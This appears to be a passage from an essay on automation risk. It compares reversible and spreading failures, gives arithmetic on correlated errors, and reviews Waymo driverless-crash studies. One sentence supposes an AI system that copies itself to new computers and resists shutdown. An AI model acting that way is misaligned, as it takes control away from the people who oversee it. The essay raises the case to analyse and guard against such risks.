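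Technicians could repair the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed. If the rule had erased the computers' data and the backups, the same mistake would have been far worse. At Chernobyl the harm was permanent, but the other reactors of that type were not in the same dangerous state that night.

The effects of an error can also spread on their own. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so most of the people who died in Sverdlovsk had been exposed to the original leak. A similar mistake with a contagious virus could have started an epidemic. A comparable AI accident might involve a system that copies itself to new computers and resists attempts to shut it down.

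The four conditions are much more dangerous if they tend to occur together. Suppose operators make 10,000 serious errors a year and each condition holds for one error in ten. If the conditions are independent, all four will hold for one error a year. But if each of the other three conditions holds for half of the errors with wide reach, independently of the others, all four will hold for 125 errors a year (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5³). An organisation combines the conditions in this way when it gives one agent control of many systems and lets it make permanent changes without delay.

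For example, suppose many electricity companies use the same AI agent, and an engineer sends every copy of it a wrong setting. The agents overload equipment that takes months to replace, and the program meant to stop them relies on the same setting. Either staged updates or an independent cut-off could contain the error. Without either, the blackout might still fall short of Grey and Segerie's threshold, but it could kill many people. The engineer's error would be no more unusual than the one at Knight Capital.

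### Removing the human

If people cause so many accidents, one solution is to remove the human operator. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on whether this works, because researchers can compare them with people doing the same job in the same cities.

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues studied 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to September 2025. Compared with human drivers, the cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 90% fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries (95% interval 78% to 100%). According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study after peer review, but the researchers work for Waymo.

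The study adjusted for Waymo driving more than most people do late at night and in dense areas, where crashes are more common. People driving at those times and places would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as average. The adjustment is reasonable, but it improves Waymo's result. If the factor were 1.5, an 82% reduction in crashes would be 73% without the adjustment.

Outside researchers found a smaller but still large difference. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless miles for IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers. They read descriptions of the crashes and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The study has not yet passed peer review and did not adjust for the time of day. The IIHS summary, *Waymo's driverless cars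 crash less often than people* (2026), gives results by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

These results have a selection problem too. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors publish little or none, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. One of these competitors, Cruise, shut down its robotaxi programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. We can conclude that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but not that removing the driver would reduce crashes at every company.

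Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two deaths in the distance Waymo's cars had driven.

A common objection is that automation moves human error to the people who design and configure the system, who, as Bainbridge noted, make errors too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because their software could let them pass stopped school buses. A careless driver who does this endangers the children at one stop, but every car with that software had the fault. Waymo could also fix them all with one update, which no one can do for careless drivers.

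Automation can lower the crash rate while adding a new risk of many crashes at once. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 900 of the 1,000 road deaths a region has each year, but bring a 1% yearly chance of a shared software failure that kills 10,000 people. Such failures would kill an average of 100 people a year, so the switch would still save 800 lives a year on average. If the chance were 10%, they would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, 100 more than the switch saved. Ten years without such a failure would be only weak evidence that the chance was low.

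Keeping a person in a nominal role may be worse than removing her. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the system too much. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an automatic check may well prevent more harm than routine human approval. People still have to decide what the AI agent may do, test its limits and be able to shut it down.

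The case for removing the supervisor is strongest when the system has a long record in the same job, each failure does limited harm, and stopping is safe. Waymo's taxis come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since a car in trouble can usually pull over. A nuclear early-warning system doesn't meet the first two, because real attacks are too rare to provide a record and acting on one false alarm, like the one Petrov dismissed, could start a war.
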